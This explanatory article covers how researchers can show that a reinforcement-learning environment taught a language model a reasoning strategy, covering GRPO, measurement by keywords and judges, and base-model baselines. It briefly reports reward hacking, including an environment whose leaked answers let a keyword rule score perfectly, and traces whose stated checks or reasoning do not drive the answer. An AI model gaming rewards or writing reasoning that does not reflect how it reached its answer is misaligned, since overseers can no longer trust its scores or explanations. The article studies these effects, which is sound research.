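# Establishing that a training environment instilled a particular reasoning strategy

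## The claim that an environment instilled a strategy, and the training behind it

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict existing text. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, many have added a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. After this stage, models often begin to abandon false starts, write short programs, or check results before giving them. A *reasoning strategy* is a recognisable way of working, such as one of these, that can appear in many different solutions. A model's *reasoning trace* is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Developers often credit a new strategy to the problems and scoring used in training, but comparing the model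 before and after training is not enough to establish this.

The best-known claim of this sort appears in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The paper describes R1-Zero, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek made by training its general-purpose model directly with reinforcement learning, without first training it to imitate worked examples. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning traces began to include reflection, in which the model re-examines earlier steps, and attempts at alternative approaches. DeepSeek says that nobody programmed these behaviours and that they "emerge as a result of the model's interaction with the reinforcement learning environment".

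Outside researchers repeated the claim in stronger words. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) wrote in the introduction to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that such reasoning "can be discovered purely from reinforcement learning", but in the background section they credited "pre-training followed by reinforcement learning". Much of the dispute is about whether a careful writer may leave out pre-training.

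### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Few developers publish every stage of a model's training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did so in *Olmo 3* for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and also released the data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely web text and academic papers. Mid-training used another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The team then trained each model on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to accustom it to long documents. The model at this point is called the *base model*.

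The base model then went through three more stages to become the version that reasons at length. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learned to imitate example responses, many with long reasoning traces. In preference tuning, it trained on pairs of responses, one better than the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a check scores the model's own answers.

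Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put reasoning traces into the mid-training data to prepare the model for the later stages. If a strategy appears during reinforcement learning, the base model may already have been trained on thousands of examples of it.

The order of stages also explains why R1-Zero drew more attention as evidence than the more polished R1, released alongside it. DeepSeek began R1's training with SFT on thousands of traces, favoring those that contained reflection and verification. It then ran reinforcement learning, used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 new training examples, started again from the base model with SFT on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. A habit of self-checking in R1 could come from any of these steps, whereas in R1-Zero it could come only from pretraining or reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues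 trained an equivalent, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, so that others could study how the base model's data affects what reinforcement learning does.

### One update, worked through

*ReSyn* (2026) describes the simplest form of the RLVR loop. The training program draws a question, the model writes several candidate solutions, and a verifier returns 1 for each correct solution and 0 for each incorrect one. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. Each complete response from the model is a *rollout*.

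The adjustment needs a standard of comparison, because a score of 1 means little on a question that the model always gets right. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict the score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, does without the second model and compares each answer with others to the same question. For a group of answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

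$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1.5; dividing by eight and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.433. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses this version of the formula; dividing by seven instead would change the results slightly. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

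Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and lowers it for the tokens in the six wrong ones. GRPO uses clipping to discourage large changes to a token's probability in a single update, and it normally adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The program then draws new questions and repeats the cycle, for thousands of steps in the case of R1-Zero.

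Under this formula, a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. If only one of the eight answers had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65. A group in which every answer has the same score produces no learning signal, because no answer differs from the mean. Which tasks can change a model therefore depends on what it can already do. For a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. They found that practitioners plan around this limit. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

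The reward calculation uses no information about how the model reached its answer. For mathematics, DeepSeek's accuracy reward compared the final answer with a reference answer. A separate format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two markers. The prompt template asked for reasoning followed by an answer, and DeepSeek deliberately left out any request for reflection or for a particular method. Such a reward can still make a strategy more common, but only if the strategy tends to appear in responses that score well.

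The group of eight shows how. Suppose that two of the answers end by substituting the result back into the equation, and that one of these is correct and the other wrong. The tokens of the first check receive +1.73 and those of the second −0.58, a sum of +1.15 in favour of checking. In general, if $n$ answers in a group use a strategy and a share $c$ of them is correct, their advantages sum to

$$\frac{n\,(c - \text{mean}(r))}{\text{std}(r)}$$

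which is positive whenever answers with the strategy are correct more often than the group as a whole. (The actual change in the weights also depends on clipping and on the length of each answer.) The condition is a correlation. Substitution is easiest when the result is a tidy number, and in textbook problems tidy numbers are more often right, so checks could spread through training without having caught a single error.

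A model can also earn a high reward without doing the intended reasoning. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a set of tasks in which a model must diagnose faults in broken training jobs. An early version leaked the answers through information attached to the prompt. A simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000 on that version, so a high reward on it would not have been evidence of diagnosis. After the designers closed the leak, the same rule scored 0.296.

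Some training setups score how the model reaches its answer. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant in which a second model grades each reasoning step. When the reward directly scores a strategy, it is much easier to attribute the strategy's spread to the reward. This is hard in cases like R1-Zero, where the strategy appears in the traces but is not part of the scoring.

### What belongs to the environment

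The *environment* is everything that determines what earns reward: the tasks, the prompt template, the tools, the length limit, the checker and the reward rule. Practitioners use the word loosely. Barber and Denain report that for some it means a single software container with one task, and for others a collection of many. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as an input template, a program that generates problems, and a verifier. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) treats it as installable software with a dataset, a procedure for running each attempt, and a "rubric" of one or more weighted reward functions.

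Any of these parts could favour one strategy over another. The sorting tasks of Zeng and colleagues do not let the model run code, so it has to sort the numbers by hand. With a code tool, the obvious strategy would be to write a one-line program. The training runs in *DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for a second attempt at a hard problem. Senghaas and colleagues found that their rule-based checker for mathematics rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, so they added a language model to re-examine whatever the rules marked wrong. Without that second check, training would have discouraged any strategy that tends to produce answers the rules cannot parse. Their web-search environment also has an optional penalty for redundant queries, which they set to zero.

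The starting model, the training algorithm and the learning rate also affect the outcome, but they are not parts of the environment. This boundary is less clear in practice. Zeng and colleagues raise the difficulty of a task whenever the model gets 90% of the current level right. Senghaas and colleagues sort problems by how often the model solves them and discard the attempts on those it always or never solves. Two base models in nominally the same environment would then train on different problems.

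People who build environments care about attribution because they often aim to do more than raise a score. Zeng and colleagues call their environments "pedagogical tools", and suggest that working through a procedure by hand could involve breaking a problem into parts, self-verification and backtracking. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and a laboratory that pays for a task to instill a strategy wastes its money if its existing mathematics tasks would have brought out that strategy anyway. Sellers are poorly placed to find out whether this has happened. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers use the environments for reinforcement learning and how much they use them to collect good solutions for the model to imitate.

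Auditors are more often concerned with a habit that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and that the company traced the habit to incentives in training. If a developer attributes such a habit to the wrong environment, changing that environment will not remove it.

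### Two meanings of "instilled", and five premises

"The environment instilled the strategy" can mean that the environment made the strategy more frequent, or that it taught the strategy. In the weaker sense, the model could already produce the strategy and now does so more often than it would have after training elsewhere. In the stronger sense, the base model would almost never have produced the whole strategy, and training in this environment built it up. Both claims are counterfactual. They compare the trained model with another model that would have to be trained, or with what the base model would have produced if sampled enough times, and even a detailed record of one training run contains neither.

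An invented example makes the difference concrete. A team trains a base model with GRPO on algebra problems. Before training, 4% of the model's responses check the answer by substituting it back into the equation; after training, 60% do. The team announces that its environment instilled the habit of checking. The announcement rests on five premises:

1. The strategy is present after training, and the team has counted it correctly.
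2. The base model used it rarely.
3. Its use rose during training.
4. Its use would have risen less in another environment.
5. The environment taught the strategy and did not only select it.

The first four together support the claim that the environment made checking more frequent, but the fifth is also needed to support the claim that it taught checking.

Each premise can be false even if the numbers are the same. The 60% may include responses that contain the words "let me check" but no actual check. The 4% may be specific to one prompt, and the same model might have used the strategy far more often with a different template. The rise from 4% to 60% may be partly due to a change of template between the two measurements, or to a round of SFT that the team ran before reinforcement learning.

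Suppose the counts are sound. The team then trains the same base model on logic puzzles, with the same algorithm and number of steps, and afterwards finds substitution checks in 50% of its responses to algebra problems. Of the original rise of 56 percentage points, 46 would have come about without any algebra in training, through something the two runs share. The algebra environment could account for the remaining ten. The second run takes as much compute as the first, and Senghaas and colleagues point out that many training frameworks entangle the environment with the training code, which makes controlled comparisons between variants difficult.

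The fifth premise looks doubtful in this example. If each response has a 4% chance of containing a check, a group of eight contains at least one about 28% of the time, and a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, about 93% of the time. Complete, working checks would have appeared within the first few training steps, and training had only to make them more common, which is selection. But the 4% is an average, and it might consist entirely of checks on simple equations with one unknown, in a model that never checks a system of three. If the trained model checks those systems too, the early samples contained no such checks to reinforce, and training may have taught them.

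## Counting a reasoning strategy in model outputs

The algebra team's figures of 4% and 60% depend on how the team decided which responses contained a check. It could have searched for keywords, asked another language model to judge each trace, written a program to recover the steps from the text, or altered the traces to see whether the answers changed. These methods can give very different figures for the same responses, because a model can write the words that usually accompany a strategy without carrying it out, or carry out a strategy that doesn't affect its answer.

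### Keywords and judges

A keyword search takes little enough compute that researchers can run it on every response from every checkpoint. It looks for phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", but a model can write these without changing its approach. For example, a model factoring $x^2 - 5x - 14$ may write "wait, let me double-check", repeat the same two factors and carry on, and the search would wrongly count this as a change of approach. The search also misses changes that the model doesn't announce, such as when it gives up on completing the square and starts factoring without comment.

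In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes of method in the middle of a trace, which they call reasoning shifts. They compared a keyword search with a stricter test on mathematics responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model. The keyword search flagged 1.20% of responses and the stricter test 0.30%, so about three in four keyword hits failed the stricter test. The stricter test also made shifts look more harmful, since responses that passed it were correct 16% of the time, compared with 26% for responses with a keyword and about 30% for the rest.

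The prompt can distort a keyword count too. The prompt for crossword clues included an instruction to start again with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed. A count of "wait" in those responses would partly measure how well the model followed that instruction.

In the stricter test, OpenAI's GPT-4o judges each trace that has a keyword hit, using a rubric that requires both an explicit cue and a material revision of the earlier idea. Uncertain or unreadable verdicts count as no shift.

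A judge can apply its rubric and still disagree with a careful reader. One sample trace concerns two integers, $a < b$, with a greatest common divisor of 210 and a least common multiple of $210^3$. The model works with prime exponents, derives $a = b$, identifies the conflict with $a < b$, and then continues with prime exponents to a wrong answer. The judge, GPT-4o, labelled this a shift. Human annotators were instructed to answer "yes" only when the model adopts a different method, and by that standard the answer is arguably no. The judge's rubric also accepted the repair of a contradiction.

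To validate the judge, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had volunteers label 20 traces. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict on 18 of them, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The volunteers agreed much less with each other (an average kappa of 0.42), so their majority verdict is a shaky standard. Matching on 18 of 20 traces with a kappa of 0.79 also implies that chance agreement was about 51%, so roughly half of the 20 traces contained shifts. Shifts make up only a few percent of the mathematics data, so false alarms matter far more there.

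### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose that the algebra team's judge recognises 80% of real checks (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 97% of responses without one (its specificity). The apparent rate then combines the real checks that the judge caught with false alarms from the remaining responses:

$$\text{apparent} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

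Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{apparent} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The corrected rate is 0.01 / 0.77, or about 1.3%, for the base model and 0.57 / 0.77, or about 74%, for the trained model. The correction changes the measured increase from 15-fold to about 57-fold. It also widens the gap between environments. The run on logic puzzles has an apparent rate of 50% and a corrected rate of 61%, which puts it 13 points below the algebra run instead of 10.

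The base model's rate is much less certain than the trained model's. If the judge's specificity were 99%, the base model's true rate would be 3.8%. If it were 96%, the true rate would be zero, and every check the judge found in the base model would be a false positive. The trained model's rate stays between 73% and 75% in all three cases. The conclusion that the base model used the strategy at all can therefore depend on a few percentage points of specificity, and a validation set of 20 traces is too small to measure specificity that precisely. A judge that wrongly flags one negative trace in ten would still label 12 out of 12 negative traces correctly 28% of the time. Estimating a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point either way takes about 1,100 negative traces.

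Sensitivity is also hard to measure for a rare strategy. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that human readers found no shifts in 100 responses without a keyword. At the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3% among such responses. The measured rate for the small model's mathematics responses, over all temperatures and checkpoints, was 2.65%, so the keyword filter could have missed as many shifts as the whole procedure found.

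The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on responses from before and after training. But a trained model may write more reflective phrases of every kind, which gives the judge more opportunities for false positives. If specificity fell to 85% on the trained model's responses, the corrected rate would be 69% instead of 74%. The team therefore needs human labels for samples from both checkpoints.

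### Longer responses

Longer responses can make a reasoning strategy appear more common, even if the judge makes no errors. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of starting a check in any stretch of 100 tokens. A 500-token response then contains at least one check with probability $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 5%. For a 5,000-token response, the probability is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or just over 39%. Training that only lengthened responses from 500 to 5,000 tokens would multiply the share containing a check by about eight.

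Longer responses have more room for a check, so the team can estimate the chance of starting one per 100 tokens. Suppose the share of responses containing a check rose from 4% to 60%. If responses stayed at 500 tokens, the chance per 100 tokens rose from 0.8% to about 17%, a twentyfold increase. If responses grew from 500 to 5,000 tokens, the chance rose from 0.8% to only 1.8%, and most of the rise in the share came from length.

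Dividing the number of checks by the number of tokens would be cruder. If a model solves each problem, checks once and stops, checking would look less frequent on problems with long solutions. Checks also add tokens, so if responses are longer because the model now checks its work, adjusting for total length removes part of the effect the team wants to measure. It is better to adjust for the length of the text before the first check, since no check has lengthened it.

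### Shifts in a million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro applied their judge to just over a million traces. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning produces the sudden mid-trace realisations, or "Aha!" moments, that DeepSeek had highlighted in R1-Zero. Using GRPO, they trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B for up to 1,000 steps on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles out of the way of a target car. They also trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, on mathematics for 500 steps. Every 50 steps they sampled eight responses to each test problem at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the sampling is.

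Their definition of an "Aha!" moment applies to one problem at one checkpoint. It has three conditions:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model failed the problem almost every time.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, few of its responses to the problem contained a shift.
3. At this checkpoint, responses with a shift are correct more often than responses overall, by more than a set margin.

One problem in the paper is to find the minimum of $1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d$ for positive numbers that sum to 1. The model first got infinity, then wrote "Instead, let's consider another strategy", applied a standard inequality and got the correct answer, 64. This was the only one of eight responses with a shift, and the only correct one. The measured gain was therefore 87.5 percentage points, based on a single response.

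"Aha!" moments were rare, partly because of how they were defined. The formal detector flagged 1.79% of the small model's responses. The default thresholds for earlier success and earlier shifts are both one in eight, and the algorithm rejects any problem that reaches either. With eight samples, a single correct answer or a single shift at any earlier checkpoint rules the problem out, so a model that had always changed method when it needed to would register almost no "Aha!" moments. By the last of 20 checkpoints, the model has written 152 responses to each problem. If shifts occurred at a steady 2.2%, the rate for mathematics at the default temperature, and were spread evenly across problems, only about 4% of problems would get that far without one.

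The broader count of shifts, without the other conditions, is a better measure of frequency. Shifts appeared in 6.3% of all traces. About 70% of these shifts were in Rush Hour attempts, and the rate excluding that puzzle is about 2.8%.

Responses with a shift were usually less accurate. The small model was correct in 2.6% of responses with a shift and 16.4% of those without, but much of this gap reflects the mix of problems. Rush Hour accounts for 83% of the small model's shifts, and the model almost never solved it, with or without a shift. In mathematics, which gives a fairer comparison, the small model was correct in 14% of responses with a shift and 33% of those without. The corresponding figures were 28% and 66% for the larger Qwen model and 28% and 46% for Llama. On crosswords, responses with a shift were more accurate (20% against 10%), but the difference was no longer statistically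 significant once the analysis compared responses to the same clue.

In mathematics, the same adjustment reduces the accuracy gap between the small model's shifted responses and its other, more accurate responses from 18 points to about 8. The gap therefore isn't just a result of shifts occurring on harder problems. It also doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model may change method when an attempt is already going badly. When the researchers prompted a second attempt with a reconsideration cue, the small model's mathematics accuracy rose from 32% to 41%, while Llama's fell from 44% to 40%.

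d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts do not become more frequent with training. Their tables of shift rates pool the checkpoints, so a reader cannot see how flat the trend was. The training also changed the models very little. The small model's accuracy rose from 31% to 35% on mathematics, from 7.7% to 10% on crosswords, and by a hundredth of a point on Rush Hour. The larger models gained 5 and 8 points on mathematics. R1-Zero gained 55 points on AIME over thousands of steps, and a run that barely improves a model is a poor test of what such training can do.

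All three models were already instruction-tuned, so the study does not, strictly speaking, measure an increase from a base model. The mathematics prompt also instructed the models to look for errors and to stay within 750 tokens. Training has less room to increase a strategy that the prompt already requests, and almost none to increase one that needs long responses.

The paper reports incompatible shift rates for DeepSeek-R1 itself on the same mathematics problems, at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the appendix. The rates for the small model's mathematics responses also conflict. At one temperature, the judge's rate is 2.17% in one table and 0.30% in the comparison with keywords. The judge also read only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, roughly a thousand tokens, so it would have missed any later shift. The study supports the conclusion that short GRPO runs on small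 models need not produce frequent or useful changes of method, but it is weak evidence about how often R1 changes method.

### Traces with known strategies

In that study, the judge could be checked only against human labels, and the humans often disagreed. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) avoids this problem by generating solutions from strategies chosen in advance. Its benchmark has six families of problems, including sorting, base conversion and linear equations, with three strategies for each. A program picks a problem and a strategy at random and writes out the solution. For example, to add 3, 7, 2 and 8, the left-to-right strategy produces the running totals 10, 12 and 20. The pairwise strategy adds 3 and 7, then 2 and 8, then the two sums.

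Altabaa and Lafferty trained language models on these solutions and ran the models' outputs through a parser. The parser checks that each solution is valid and identifies its strategy from the order of the steps, without needing cue words or a rubric.

A parser has trouble telling apart strategies that leave the same trace. In the paper's example of sorting the list 5, 2, 8, 1, 4, bubble sort and merge sort pass through the same first two arrangements, so a response that stops there could be using either one. On a grid, if the goal lies directly to the right of the start, the strategies "right first", "down first" and "alternating" all give the same path. A parser also depends on a fixed format. If reinforcement learning led a model to explain its sums in sentences, the parser could stop detecting a strategy even though only the layout had changed.

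The benchmark would help calibrate judges. A team could generate as many labelled traces as it liked, run its judge on them, and precisely estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for those tasks. It could also start with a model that has a known mix of strategies and see which ones a reward favours. Altabaa and Lafferty did no reinforcement learning, and none of their 18 strategies is a habit like backtracking or checking an answer. Error rates measured on such regular traces may not carry over to ordinary prose.

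They also found that a simple classifier could often identify the strategy from the model's internal activations, especially at steps specific to that strategy. Such a classifier might detect changes of method that don't show in the wording, but training it would require labelled examples.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

An output can be correctly labeled as using a strategy even if the strategy had no effect on the answer, because GRPO can also reinforce checks that never catch an error. To test whether the strategy had an effect, researchers must intervene by removing part of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

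Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, do this for whole traces. They cut a trace off after its first $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to the answer it reached with the full trace of $T$ tokens. They repeat this for every $k$ and average the distance from the final probability $p_T$:

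$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

CIR stands for "causal importance of reasoning". JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the model's final answer or any other answer. If the model gives its final answer a probability of 90% from the first token onwards, every term is zero and so is the score. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% for the second, each term in the first half is 0.53 bits and the score is about 0.27.

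Yu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and problems. For their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 tasks during training and ended below 0.1 on 18. A second score, which measures whether GPT-4o-mini would give the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together, fell on 17 tasks. On a task that requires a series of matrix operations, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate matrices.

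The team then trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned finished about 5 points less accurate on average than the one that didn't. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points. A rise in some strategy on the first group of tasks would therefore be poor evidence that the environment had made the strategy useful, since the model could learn those tasks just as well without written reasoning.

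On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on worked examples of reasoning from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, before running RLVR. With 64 of these examples, causal importance ended near 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both scores, with accuracy close to that of ordinary RLVR. How much the answer depends on the reasoning therefore also varies with the training recipe, and counting strategies would not reveal it.

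The measure covers a whole trace, so it doesn't show which step mattered. To test a single strategy, the algebra team could cut each response just before the substitution check, make the model answer there, and compare that answer with the original. But a check that confirms a correct result leaves the answer unchanged, so it would seem to have no effect in that response even if the model would have acted on a failed check. If the first result is right 90% of the time and checking repairs half of the errors, removing the check would change the answer in only 5% of responses, and a sample of 20 would show no change about 36% of the time. The team should include enough responses in which the first result was wrong, since only those contain an error for the check to repair.

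## How often the base model already uses the strategy

The algebra team's second premise is that its base model rarely checked an answer by substitution. A base model's behavior varies so much with the prompt and sampling settings that "rarely" means little until the team says how it sampled the model. The team's first baseline should use the same mix of problems, prompt template, temperature and length limit as the training run, because GRPO can only reinforce what appears in rollouts generated with those settings.

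Researchers often train under one set of conditions and test under another, so a baseline measured at the test settings can mislead. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model at a temperature of 1.0 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and tested it at 0.6 with a limit of 31,744. A baseline at the test settings would include checks that come after the 4,096th token, which training could never have rewarded. It would also give a misleading picture of how responses begin. The untrained model opens with a paragraph break and "Okay" about 14% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, but 28% of its responses at the test settings began that way. The two figures come from different problems, but a lower temperature favours whatever is already likely, which probably explains much of the gap.

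### Default and elicited rates

The first word of a response can change how often the base model uses checking phrases. When Wang and colleagues forced the model to start with "Okay", these phrases appeared in 97% of 2,000 responses, compared with 5% of another 2,000 when they forced it to start with "To". Some of the phrases may not introduce a real check, but neither opening is an instruction to check.

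The same model therefore has two baselines worth reporting. The *default rate* is how often it uses the strategy under the training run's settings, and the *elicited rate* is the highest rate found by searching over other templates, temperatures and openings. Any rise during training starts from the default rate, so that rate bears on the weaker claim that the environment made checking more frequent. The elicited rate bears on the stronger claim that the environment taught the model to check. If adding one neutral word makes an untrained model check nearly every answer, training did not have to build the habit from nothing. This result doesn't count against the weaker claim, because the model checked much less often without the word.

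An elicited rate proves less when the prompt reveals more of the strategy. An instruction to substitute the answer back into the equation reveals nearly all of it, so a model that follows the instruction shows only that it can carry out a check. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) describes a less explicit prompt, in which the model receives incorrect reasoning followed by the word "Wait,". In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B reasoning from a model already fine-tuned to reason at length, cut off just before that model reflected. Qwen2.5-1.5B then reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with 0.6% by default. But the borrowed text ended at a point where the other model had reflected, and Qwen2.5-1.5B might seldom have reached such a point on its own. "Okay" reveals much less, although its effect comes from the model's training data.

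A search can also miss a prompt that works. Wang and colleagues looked for effective openings among those the model was already likely to write. "Okay" has a probability of about 1.3 in 100,000 when it directly follows the prompt with no paragraph break, so their search missed it. Forcing the model to begin with it raised accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 75%. They found no opening that helped Llama 3.1-8B, but this rules out only the openings they tried.

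If the team tries many templates and reports only the best result, it can overestimate how often the base model uses the strategy. Suppose that it tries 20 templates with 100 responses each, and that the true rate is 4% under all of them. There is a 62% chance that at least one template will show a rate of 8% or more. To avoid this, the team should choose the template on one set of problems and measure the rate on another.

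### What a reading of zero excludes

Suppose that the team samples $n$ responses and finds no checks at all. If the true rate is $p$ and the responses are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 500 responses, the team can exclude only rates above 0.6%. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, reports a keyword measure of backtracking that was 0.00 for one base model, in both 169 correct and 342 incorrect traces. Even if none of those 511 traces contained backtracking, the model's true rate could still be as high as one response in 170.

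A training run samples far more responses than a typical baseline test. A run of 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, samples 1,024,000 responses. If the base model uses a strategy once in 10,000 responses, and that rate stays the same, the strategy will appear about a hundred times during the run. A baseline of 500 responses would miss it 95% of the time. Finding no uses in 500 responses puts an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate, which is compatible with more than 6,000 uses during the run. To show that the expected number of uses during the run is less than one, the team would need about three million baseline responses with no use of the strategy, three times as many as the run samples.

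Sampling a strategy during training does not guarantee that it will be reinforced. A hundred occurrences over 1,000 steps is an average of one every ten steps, and only some of them would receive a positive advantage. An experiment would be needed to show whether a few dozen such responses could start a lasting rise in the strategy's use, because finding no uses in 500 base-model responses does not answer that question.

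The $3/n$ rule is also too optimistic if the responses come in clusters. Suppose the model uses a strategy on only one problem in a hundred. A baseline of eight responses to each of 63 problems has a 53% chance of missing every such problem, whereas one response to each of 500 problems has less than a 1% chance. The team should spread its samples over as many problems as possible.

If a strategy occurs once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three real uses, and a judge with a specificity of 97% would raise about 900 false alarms. People would have to read every response the judge flagged. Measuring the probability of a fixed phrase takes fewer responses, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Wang and colleagues used this to measure a probability of 1.3 in 100,000 with only 100 problems. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs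 in Language Models* (2024) studies single-token outputs that are too rare for ordinary sampling. But a model can word a check in many ways and begin it anywhere in a response, so the probability of one phrase at one position is a poor guide to how often the model uses the strategy.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Within days of R1-Zero's release, several groups reported that they had reproduced its "Aha!" moments in much smaller models. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Sea AI Lab asked whether the base models had already been reflecting before this training. They tested base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama 3 families on 500 questions from the MATH training set, covering every subject and difficulty level. Each model answered each question eight times at each of ten temperatures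 from 0.1 to 1.0, giving 40,000 responses per model. The team tried the templates from R1-Zero and SimpleRL-Zero, one of the reproductions, and used whichever one each model followed better.

Liu and colleagues found reflection before reinforcement learning in every model family they tested except Llama 3. They searched for human-verified phrases, leaving out "wait" because it often appeared without reflection. The Qwen models wrote "recheck", "rethink" and "try again", while DeepSeek-Math wrote "let's think again". The Qwen2.5 models reflected most, and most open reproductions of R1-Zero had started from them. Reflection tended to be more common at higher temperatures, so a baseline sampled at a low temperature could understate how often the model reflects when sampled during training.

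Much of this reflection did not help. In responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Liu and colleagues saw the model confirm a correct answer, fix a wrong one, replace a correct answer with a wrong one, or keep reconsidering without reaching a valid answer. They called the last two "superficial self-reflection". In one example, the model correctly found $x = 12$ and then changed it to $x = 4$.

They also counted reflective phrases in responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and found most of them in responses with a wrong final answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model solved only 33% of MATH-500 problems with the SimpleRL-Zero template in their later tests. If reflection had no effect and occurred equally often in right and wrong responses, about two thirds of it would appear in wrong ones. A better test would compare responses to the same question with and without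 reflection.

The algebra team should record how often the base model's checks catch an error, as well as how often it checks. If the base model's checks almost never catch an error and the trained model's often do, training has changed the checks in a way that their frequency doesn't show. Liu and colleagues believe that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into effective reflection. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A correctly formatted wrong answer earned 0.1 and a correct answer earned 1. Responses became shorter for the first 88 steps, while the model learned the format, and then longer as it retried more often and solved more puzzles. However, they did not report the share of retries that corrected an error before and after training.

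### Templates and DeepSeek-V3-Base

The pilot study had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Six weeks later, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it and also examined how templates affect base models. A base model has learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. The DeepSeek and Llama models answered more often with R1-Zero's template. The Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time without a template.

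For two Qwen2.5-Math models, accuracy on MATH-500 varied enormously with the prompt:

| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Four worked examples | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| No template | 61.8% | 69.0% |

Liu and colleagues report that dropping the template improved Qwen's performance on five benchmarks by about 60% compared with the usual prompt with four worked examples. They suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained questions joined directly to their answers.

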